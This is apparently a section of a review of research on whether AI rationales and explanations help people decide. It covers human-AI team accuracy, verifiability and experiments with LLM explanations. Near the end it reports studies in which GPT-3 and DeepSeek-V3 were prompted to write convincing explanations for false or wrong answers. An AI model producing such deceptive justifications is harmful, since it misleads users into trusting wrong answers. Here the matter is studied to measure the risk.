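If people learn something from a rationale, they should be able to use it to answer other questions. Joshi and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA with three kinds of follow-up question. The first kind rephrased the original question. The second used the same reasoning but had the opposite answer. For example, a rationale for why the Moscow Kremlin fits inside Disneyland gives the area of each, which also answers whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. The third applied similar reasoning to a related question, such as one about oranges after one about fruits rich in vitamin C.

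People answered each follow-up question before and after reading the rationale for the original one. "Useful" rationales improved their accuracy, while "not useful" ones often reduced it. This is expected for rephrased questions, because a rationale that corrects an answer should also correct it when the question is worded differently. Questions that require similar reasoning are a better test. On these, useful rationales produced larger gains than unsure ones, but accuracy was higher with unsure rationales (72%, compared with 46%). Both results make sense if people who got the original question right already knew enough to answer the related one.

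Joshi and colleagues turned this test into an automatic score called GEN-U, in which two small T5 models replace the person. One answers the follow-up questions without the rationale and the other answers them with it. Each question gets

- 1 if the answer is wrong without the rationale and right with it
- 0 if both answers are right
- −1 if the answer with the rationale is wrong.

The rationale's score is the most common of these values. Its Theil's U with the human categories was 0.23, compared with 0.035 for the model's accuracy, but Joshi and colleagues still consider 0.23 low.

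They then used GEN-U as a reward to train the smaller T5 model. The share of useful rationales rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that were not useful fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. The model's own accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. With 458 test questions, the gain in useful rationales and the drop in accuracy each amount to about nine questions. Changes this small could be due to chance.

### Studies with newer models

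Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. Current models would answer far more of these questions correctly, so fewer of their rationales would argue for a wrong answer, and the "not useful" share would probably fall. Some of that improvement would come from better answers rather than better explanations, so it would be even more important to include a group that sees only the answer.

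The closest recent study is *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which compared ordinary text rationales with interactive graphs of the same argument. Its 204 participants answered a question, read a rationale from GPT-5.4 and answered again. For verbal reasoning, graphs led to better-calibrated trust, meaning roughly that people relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong. But people found the graphs more demanding and less satisfying. For visual reasoning, people found graphs more engaging and helpful, but their trust was less well calibrated.

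Rationales can also change people's minds without teaching them anything. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found answers to commonsense questions. Language models' rationales for and against an answer both shifted the ratings, although people need little help from a model with common sense. A test like Joshi and colleagues' would count a persuasive rationale for a right answer as useful even if its reasons were bad. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations of wrong answers made people less accurate.

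A rationale's usefulness also depends on what the reader already knows. *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4's answers to "why" questions, written for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. Raters who did not know the intended level identified it correctly for only 50% of GPT-4's explanations, compared with 79% of those the researchers had selected from websites. Readers also found GPT-4's explanations about 20% less suited to their own needs than the website explanations. A single share of "useful" rationales, averaged over all readers, would not show such differences. These results are ratings rather than tests of what people learned, and the model dates from 2023.

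### Ratings of reasoning traces and their value for training

Reasoning traces show another gap between what people like and what works. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared four texts for questions about which events in a person's life overlapped in time:

- raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, kept only if the final answer was correct
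- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o mini, in under 100 words
- post-hoc explanations by GPT-4o mini, based on the traces
- correct traces that a program generated by picking out the relevant facts.

Each text went to a different group of 25 people, who read five examples and rated them from 1 to 5. Higher is better in the first two result columns, and lower is better in the last two.

| Text | Could follow each step | Consistent with the facts | Mental demand | Frustration |
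|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 trace | 3.46 | 3.34 | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 4.24 | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 4.28 | 4.29 | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Program-generated trace | 4.84 | 4.84 | 2.31 | 2.42 |

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of text. The ranking of the texts by model accuracy was nearly the reverse of their ranking by people's ratings. Raw R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, while the program-generated traces, which people rated easiest to follow, were among the least effective. A long trace that explores and checks several possibilities may give a model more to learn from, but it is tiring to read.

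Some of these numbers should be read with caution. Bhambri and colleagues call the ratings medians, but they are presumably averages, because 25 people each gave one whole-number rating for mental demand and the median of those would be a whole number. The reported test also finds no significant difference in mental demand between raw traces and post-hoc explanations (p = 0.21), which is hard to reconcile with the large gap between their averages.

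The participants saw the model's answer from the start and never had to answer a question, so the study measures how readable the texts seemed rather than how much they helped. Bhambri and colleagues recommend using reasoning traces only to improve performance and writing separate explanations for users. Separate explanations suit readers who want a clear argument, but readers who see only these may miss what influenced the model. Young's hint experiments showed that visible answers often leave out hints that the traces mention.

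## Experiments on decisions made with AI advice and explanations

Joshi and colleagues counted how often people answered correctly after reading a rationale. Someone who receives advice from an AI also has to decide whether to follow it. In the standard experiment on such decisions, researchers randomly assign people to three groups. The first group answers questions alone, the second sees the AI's recommendation, and the third sees the recommendation with an explanation. Only the comparison between the last two groups shows what the explanation adds, because an accurate recommendation helps people even without an explanation.

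Many researchers also test whether a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, a result called complementary performance. If the team does worse than the AI alone, accuracy would be higher without the person, although there may be legal or moral reasons to keep a person in charge.

### The arithmetic of team accuracy

Let p be the share of questions the AI gets right, k the share of its right answers that people keep, and c the share of its wrong answers that they correct. Then

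team accuracy = p · k + (1 − p) · c

The table applies this to an invented explanation that makes people accept more of the AI's answers, whether they are right or wrong.

| | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Team accuracy if the AI is 80% accurate | Team accuracy if the AI is 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 95% | 30% | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| With explanation | 98% | 15% | 81.4% | 89.7% |

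When the AI is 80% accurate and gives no explanation, people get 4 questions per 100 wrong that the AI got right and correct 6 of its mistakes, so they finish 2 points ahead of it. With the explanation, they get only 1.6 such questions wrong but correct only 3 mistakes, so their lead falls to 1.4 points.

When the AI is right 90% of the time, the same explanation raises team accuracy by 1.2 points. People agree with the AI more often, but they are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. They would be even more accurate if they accepted all of its answers. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make an explanation look useful even if it only makes people more likely to agree with the AI.

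Rejecting a wrong AI answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only the right one, but with five choices, people still have to find the right answer among the other four.

### Advice from a much better judge

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by paid workers. People are known to be bad at this, while a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word got 87% right. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews.

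| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Recommendation | 61.9% |
| Recommendation and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| Recommendation and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Recommendation and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights and raised accuracy by more than 10 points over the recommendation alone. But every group was much less accurate than the classifier, so people could have made the same gain by following its recommendations more often, without judging them any better.

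Two further results suggest that this is mostly what happened. Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that shaded words at random. People followed the recommendation in 73.4% of cases with the random heatmap and 78.7% with the real one, and both rates were significantly higher than without a heatmap. The real heatmap evidently contained some useful information, but meaningless shading was persuasive too. People were also more likely to follow the recommendation when they were falsely told that the classifier was only 50% accurate, even though such advice would be no better than a coin toss.

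The published averages also give rough values for k and c. People with the real heatmap were right 72.5% of the time and agreed with an 87% accurate classifier 78.7% of the time. This implies that they accepted about 79% of its right answers and 74% of its wrong ones, so they could barely distinguish between them.

### Confidence scores as the control

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) point out that in earlier studies where explanations improved the accuracy of human-AI teams, the AI alone would have done better than the team. They therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 LSAT questions.

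Everyone who received advice also saw the AI's confidence in it, such as "62.7%". This is a demanding test, because an explanation has to help beyond a number that most systems can easily produce. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every question whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach by just copying the AI.

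For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that contributed most to the AI's answer. Other versions also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low. One of the researchers selected highlights by hand, as an upper bound on quality. For the LSAT questions, no automatic method wrote reasonable explanations at the time, so the researchers shortened explanations from a preparation book and wrote their own arguments for the wrong choices.

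People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score got 89% of the beer reviews right, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI alone, so they achieved complementary performance without any explanation. People who saw LIME's highlights got 88% right. No explanation significantly improved on the confidence score in any of the three tasks. For LIME on beer reviews, a benefit of more than about one percentage point is unlikely, given the reported averages and their spread.

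On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, people instead corrected somewhat more of the AI's mistakes when they saw the highlights, perhaps because most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Presenting arguments for both answers when the AI's confidence was low made people agree with it less in those cases, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

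One reason may be that people already knew from the confidence score where to be careful. In each set of reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 it was most confident about and on 18 of the other 25, so seven of its eight mistakes were in the low-confidence half. People still needed help working out the right answers in that half, or finding the one mistake the AI was confident about.

The LSAT result is also limited evidence about rationales in general. The researchers gave the wrong choices arguments that matched those for the right choices in tone and length. This imitates an AI that argues equally well for any answer, and such rationales would be unlikely to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment shows that fluent arguments for wrong answers are dangerous, but it didn't measure how often a real model writes them.

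### Showing people how the model works

Highlights from LIME only approximate how a model works, so people might do better with a complete and accurate account of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using apartment prices in New York City. Their model was a short formula that added, among other things, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment, but both versions made the same predictions for the apartments used in these comparisons.

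The first of four experiments had 1,250 participants. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output, so the formula was an excellent explanation by the standard of simulatability. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. They would have been more accurate if they had followed it more closely, since the model was better than they were.

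The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the error less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the American average.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far the model moved them:

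weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved halfway to the prediction, so their weight of advice is 0.5. Seeing the model's formula did not significantly change this measure, and this time people who saw it were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the formula had distracted people in the earlier experiments from noticing how odd the apartment was.

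Another experiment, with 800 new participants, tested this idea by warning some of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the price. With the warning, people made better estimates, and seeing the formula no longer made them significantly worse.

People who saw both the model's formula and the warning did no better than people who saw only the warning, even though the formula showed why the model overpriced the apartment. It added $350,000 per bathroom, and the researchers had used that figure to choose an apartment that the model would overprice. The participants were lay people estimating prices in an online study, and a property valuer might have made better use of the formula.

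Specialists may not benefit much from explanations, at least those that highlight parts of an image. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The last difference was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the conditions in that order, so even this small gain may have come from looking at the scans again.

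### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with a Hedges' g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, so if people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, −0.23 would mean a loss of 2.3 points.

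Combining people with AI improved performance when people were better than the AI and worsened it when the AI was better. This fits the arithmetic above, because a stronger AI leaves people fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to wrongly override.

A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), points in the same direction. It uses AI agents to search for new experiments, extract their results and update the average, with very little human involvement. The current estimate is −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the difference between the estimates is not good evidence that teams have become worse since 2024.

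Both averages compare a team with its better member. They don't measure the effect of explanations, which would require comparing teams that have explanations with teams that don't. They do show how hard complementary performance is to achieve. With a useful explanation, a team may still perform worse than a very accurate AI alone.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations often fail to improve decisions because they help only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. They add that, to be worth using, an explanation must make verification easier than solving the problem from scratch.

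Their main example is based on *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), in which people had to choose the correct exit of a maze. The AI recommends an exit and can explain its choice by drawing a path. Without the path, people must either trust the AI or solve the maze themselves, which takes a long time if the maze is large. If the AI draws the path, they only have to check whether it crosses a wall.

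Fok and Weld simplify the task to deciding whether a maze has any way out. A valid path proves that it does, but if the path is invalid, there may still be another way through. The person then has to solve the maze, but only when the AI has failed to prove its answer.

If people can recognize every right answer this way and solve the rest alone, then

team accuracy = p + (1 − p) · h

where h is their own accuracy on the remaining questions. Fok and Weld give the example of Avery, who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy. Avery's AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations reveal when it is right. Together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Even a bad AI can help if checking its answers is easy. The calculation assumes that Avery does as well on the remaining images as on all of them, which would be too optimistic if the AI mainly recognized the easy ones.

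Whether a reader can use an explanation to verify an AI's answer depends on the question as well as the explanation's format. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. But suppose an AI labels a movie review "positive" and highlights a passage praising the special effects. The review may still end by calling the movie terrible. The reader can find this out only by reading the rest, and nothing in the highlight indicates that they need to.

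For many important decisions, no one can verify the right answer at the time. A judge who wants to know whether a defendant will reoffend can check that the AI used the correct age and criminal record, but no explanation can prove what the defendant will do. If Fok and Weld are right, better explanation methods won't solve this problem.

### Twenty-nine experimental settings

Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 settings from earlier studies. For each setting, they judged whether the explanations enabled verification and recorded whether the team achieved complementary performance.

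| Explanation enables verification | No complementary performance | Complementary performance, but also without explanations | Clear complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The five successful settings were mazes, quiz questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions with interactive rationales. Two of the three settings in the middle column come from Bansal and colleagues' study.

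The five settings where Fok and Weld judged that explanations enable verification are exactly the five successful ones. The chance of picking those five at random from the 29 settings is 1 in 118,755, so luck is not a serious explanation. However, knowing the results might have influenced their judgments. They describe no procedure for deciding which explanations enable verification, mention no independent raters, and don't say whether they made these judgments before looking at the results.

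Some of Fok and Weld's classifications are debatable. Two settings used multiple-choice questions about long texts, with rationales as explanations. Fok and Weld classify the interactive version as enabling verification, but not the static one. This may well be correct, because people can ask an interactive system for missing evidence. But interaction could also help in other ways, such as by making people think longer about the question. The LSAT questions are another difficult case, since a careful reader can check a good argument about a logic puzzle.

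The outcomes can also be disputed. Fok and Weld count the quiz study as a success, but an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, who include both Fok and Weld, listed it as a case without complementary performance. According to that paper, the quiz study described the AI as better than top trivia players but did not report its exact accuracy on the study's questions.

The QED experiment described earlier is a useful test because it isn't in the table. Highlighting the sentence with the evidence should have made the answer easy to check, much as in the Einstein example. But neither the highlight nor the full explanation improved people's judgments by much, so people may not check an answer even when an explanation makes it easy to do so.

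Defenders of the account could reply that checking still took too much effort. Fok and Weld do describe verification as a matter of degree that depends on the reader, the task and the presentation. But if every failure is taken to show that checking took too much effort, no experiment could count against the account. Researchers would need to measure the effort separately, for instance by timing how long people take to work out whether an answer is correct with and without the explanation, and then use that measurement to predict which explanations will help.

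Fok and Weld suggest a good experiment, in which the outcome is predicted in advance. People have to say which of three exits has the shortest path from the start of a maze. Drawing the AI's path to its recommended exit shouldn't help much, because another exit might be closer, but drawing the shortest path to each exit should help, because people can compare them.

### Information that people don't already have

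*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) instead proposes measuring how much better an ideal decision maker could do with a person's own judgment and the explanation than with the judgment alone. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what enables verification. If people already notice everything an explanation points out, it has no value by this measure, however accurate it is.

The paper applies this measure to data from two earlier experiments. In the experiment on deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In the experiment on whether texts were positive or negative, explanations hardly helped, and the analysis shows that they contained very little that people's own judgments didn't already reflect. This makes sense, because most people can tell praise from criticism without help but don't know which words suggest that a review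 is fake.

This only seems to conflict with Fok and Weld's claim that highlights don't enable verification in either task, because the two accounts concern different outcomes. An explanation can make people more accurate by adding information, as with the deceptive texts, and still leave them much less accurate than the AI. Verification matters more for the harder goal of outperforming the AI, because people then have to find its mistakes.

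Researchers can also use the information measure to choose explanations. They can first have people make decisions without explanations, see what information they miss, and then choose explanations that supply it. However, the measure describes what an ideal reader could gain, and real readers may ignore or misunderstand the information.

### Whether faithfulness matters for decisions

Fok and Weld call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to decisions of this kind. This is true in the maze, because a valid path proves that there is a way out whether the AI found it by searching, guessed the answer and drew the path afterwards, or got the path from another program. Conversely, the formula for apartment prices was a perfectly faithful explanation, but it did not help people notice the model's mistakes.

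The claim is much less convincing when people can't verify the answer, which Fok and Weld say is the usual situation. They mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. The highlight gives a doctor good reason to distrust the diagnosis only if the mark really influenced the AI. If the highlight is unfaithful, the AI may have based its diagnosis on a tumor, and the doctor would be rejecting a sound answer because of a false explanation.

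Fok and Weld reply that such warnings rarely work in practice, because an AI can be wrong for a reason that sounds good or right for a bad reason. Even when the warning is justified, the doctor knows only that the AI's diagnosis is unreliable and still has to make their own. These are fair points about how much a faithful explanation helps, but they don't make it irrelevant.

Faithfulness also matters more when people use the same system repeatedly. A doctor who learns that an AI relies on marks outside the lung can be careful with later scans that have them. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people understand an AI's abilities over time. They limit their claim to a single isolated decision, but most people who use an AI at work make more than one decision with it.

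### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

Researchers often say that people rely on an AI appropriately if they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is a poor standard. For example, two loan applications might have identical details and receive the same advice from the AI, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By this standard, a banker who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nobody could have told the two cases apart.

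Some researchers prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when the AI is *expected* to do better than the person. Someone who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and this is sensible even in the rare case where the AI is wrong.

How accurate a person should expect the AI to be, compared with themselves, depends on the information they have. Past accuracy alone always favors the same side, so following it can't produce complementary performance. People can achieve complementary performance if they know how well the AI does in particular situations. Experienced photographers, for example, let the camera choose the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. The AI's answer can also be informative if the AI rarely gives false alarms but often misses real problems. Fok and Weld think an explanation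 seldom adds to this information unless it lets the person verify the answer.

Outcome-graded reliance is also a poor measure of how well a team performs. Suppose Blake uses the same AI as Avery but is only 50% accurate alone. Both can tell when the AI is right, so they accept its correct answers and reject its wrong ones, and both have essentially perfect outcome-graded reliance. Yet Avery's team reaches 82% accuracy and Blake's 55%, because Blake is worse at finding the correct answer after rejecting the AI's.

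For a single decision, it is fairer to judge a person's strategy than the outcome, but strategy is harder to measure. An experiment records whether the AI was right, not what the person should have expected, and researchers can disagree about which clues a reasonable person would have used. Judging by outcome is less of a problem over many decisions, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. The rates k and c are graded by outcome, and together with the AI's accuracy they determine the team's accuracy.

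## Whether language models' explanations help people spot wrong answers

Most of the experiments described so far used highlights, formulas or arguments that researchers prepared by hand. Language models can now write a justification for any answer, right or wrong. Newer experiments test whether reading these justifications helps people notice wrong answers, and their results conflict.

### Exam problems that people can't check

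In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted problems that people could follow but not solve, so they took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes. They recruited high school graduates online. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. Each correct judgment earned a 25-cent bonus.

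There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the third saw a summary of that trace by GPT-4o mini. For the other two groups, another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote explanations after R1 had answered. For one group, it was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. For the other, it gave reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect.

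| What people saw with the problem | Accuracy | Right answers accepted (recall) | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 60.9% | 53% | 47.3% |
| Supporting explanation | 58.3% | 75.0% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 55% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 52% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 47% | 40.9% |

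The share of wrong answers accepted follows from the two columns before it. Half of the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected. Therefore

wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 · accuracy

For the answer-only group, this share is 1 + 0.609 − 1.076 = 0.533. Palod and colleagues also report the share directly, and their figures are within about one percentage point of those calculated here.

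False trust is their main measure. It is the share of answers a person judged correct that were actually wrong:

false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted)

### The conclusion about false trust

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and supporting explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. This contradicts their own table, in which the answer-only group had the highest false trust of the five groups, at 47.3%. They also describe the two-sided explanation as the "only condition that reduces false trust below the no-explanation baseline", but all four kinds of explanation did so.

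According to a footnote, the answer-only group's figure was high because people had limited knowledge of the subjects. That is probably true, but the other groups came from the same population, so their limited knowledge doesn't support the claim that explanations made false trust worse.

The claim is closer to the truth for the share of wrong answers accepted. People who read a supporting explanation accepted 58% of the wrong answers, compared with 53% for people who saw only the answer. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, still fell because the supporting-explanation group also accepted many more right answers. Given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the answer-only group would accept 61 right and 53 wrong, making 47% of its accepted answers wrong. The supporting-explanation group would accept 75 right and 58 wrong, making 44% wrong. People who read the trace accepted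 a share of wrong answers only about two percentage points higher than the answer-only group, and people who read the summary accepted a slightly lower share.

The groups are too small to support firm conclusions, as each made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The two-sided explanation reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by about 6 points, but the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 14 points either way. It raised accuracy by 7 points, with a margin of 10. These margins are calculated as if all judgments were independent, but each person made eight, so the real margins are probably wider. The paper calls some differences significant, but its main results include no significance tests. The best-supported finding is that traces and supporting explanations raised the acceptance of right answers by about 15 points, which only just exceeds the margin of error.

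The two-sided explanation looks promising, but the printed example suggests a weakness. One of the arguments against a correct solution to an integral was that a sign error in one step would lead to option B, not that the solution contained such an error. A warning like this applies to almost any solution, so it does little to help readers judge whether a particular one is correct.

The tie in accuracy between the trace and the two-sided explanation also depends on half of the answers being wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would judge 73% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation.

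People also said whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the supporting explanations and 57% of the traces, although only the traces came from the model that had answered. When people called a trace helpful, they had accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were right. When they called it unhelpful, they had accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were right. An unconvincing trace may be a useful warning sign, or people may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion, since they rated it after judging the answer.

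### A large gain on LSAT questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped a lot. They divided 80 university students with backgrounds in science and engineering into four groups of 20. Each student answered ten LSAT logic questions with advice from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten AI answers were right.

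| What people saw | Right AI answers kept | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With the AI's probability for each choice | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The first two result columns are the rates k and c from the formula for team accuracy, and with p = 0.6 they give the last column. Of the 24 points that ChatGPT-5's explanations added to team accuracy, 16 came from people keeping more of the AI's right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones, so the explanations did more than make people agree with the AI more often. People also did better than the AI's 60%, but the study had no group that answered the LSAT questions alone, so it can't fully establish complementary performance.

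The same kind of help showed no clear benefit on a visual task, RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out which of eight images completes a pattern. Another 100 participants solved ten puzzles each, and the AI was again right on six. People working alone got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI advice got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among those four. People who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes.

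A smaller experiment with 27 people measured the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation separately. Accuracy on the puzzles was 37.0% before people saw any advice, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw an explanation, either text or a heatmap. Average confidence on a five-point scale hardly changed after people saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61), but rose to 3.81 after they saw the explanation.

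### What might account for the difference

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. That is plausible, but their prompts for the two tasks also differed. They prompted ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences on each of the four answer choices for the LSAT questions, but to explain only the best choice for the puzzles.

Whether an explanation covers the other possible answers could matter a great deal. When ChatGPT-5 picked the wrong answer to an LSAT question, the reader also had a short assessment of the right one and could compare them. The supporting explanations in Palod and colleagues' study contained only reasons for the AI's answer. Their two-sided explanations were closer to the LSAT ones, and people accepted the fewest wrong answers with them. But these included reasons to doubt the AI's answer without assessing the alternatives.

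The tasks also differ in how much a reader can check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check an explanation against the text. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose problems whose answers people couldn't verify. On Fok and Weld's account of verification, this difference alone would lead to better results on the LSAT questions.

No study has isolated either explanation. The studies used different people, models and tasks. Palod and colleagues asked people only whether an answer was correct, while Cohen and colleagues asked people to choose one. A direct test would give two groups the same LSAT questions and show one group an explanation of the AI's choice and the other explanations of all the choices.

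The LSAT gain also needs replication, because all the evidence about wrong answers comes from four questions. The paper reports the same test statistic for differences in accuracy and in error correction, which is probably a copying mistake, so the significance of one of these results is unclear. Still, a 24-point difference in accuracy is too large to dismiss as noise.

### Longer explanations and more confidence

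People may also judge how sure a model is from its explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and the questions were multiple-choice exam questions or trivia.

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. The researchers measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones using AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' own confidence had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with about 0.59 or 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' confidence contained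 useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed very little of it.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and still more confident with long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no reasons.

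People were also much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". To estimate the effect of matching this wording to the model's own confidence, Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the responses in which the two already matched. In those responses, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing responses, so a new experiment would provide stronger evidence.

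Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, because they didn't know enough about the subjects to find a better one. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

### Explanations written to mislead

The wrong answers in these experiments were ordinary model errors. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested deliberately misleading explanations with 1,192 people. Each person rated how true 20 news headlines or trivia statements seemed, and could revise each rating after seeing feedback from an AI. About half of the feedback was deceptive. Some people saw only a verdict of "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

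Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than an incorrect verdict alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking weren't necessarily protected. However, people found deceptive explanations less credible when the verdict didn't follow from them. For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", and the deceptive explanation cited a bus tour with a different name. Even if the tour were real, it wouldn't show that the headline was true.

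The researchers filtered GPT-3's output for quality and checked it by hand, so the experiment tests good deceptive explanations rather than typical ones. The paper also misclassifies at least one statement. It gives "The black box in a plane is black" as an example of a true statement and treats the explanation that black boxes are bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation became better informed. This one trivia item doesn't undermine the result for headlines.

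Whether a misleading explanation is an honest mistake or deception may matter little to the person reading it. Palod and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to explain why a wrong answer was correct, which is much the same task GPT-3 had when it completed "This is TRUE because" for a false headline.

### A measure of error verifiability

Experiments with people are slow, and their results depend on how often the AI is right. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a score called error verifiability, which measures how well a model's justifications help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

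The score uses two judgments of each answer. A rater first judges whether it is correct without seeing a justification, and these judgments sort the answers into four cells. A rater then judges the answers again with the justification, and v is the share of correct judgments in each cell. The overall score gives the cells equal weight:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

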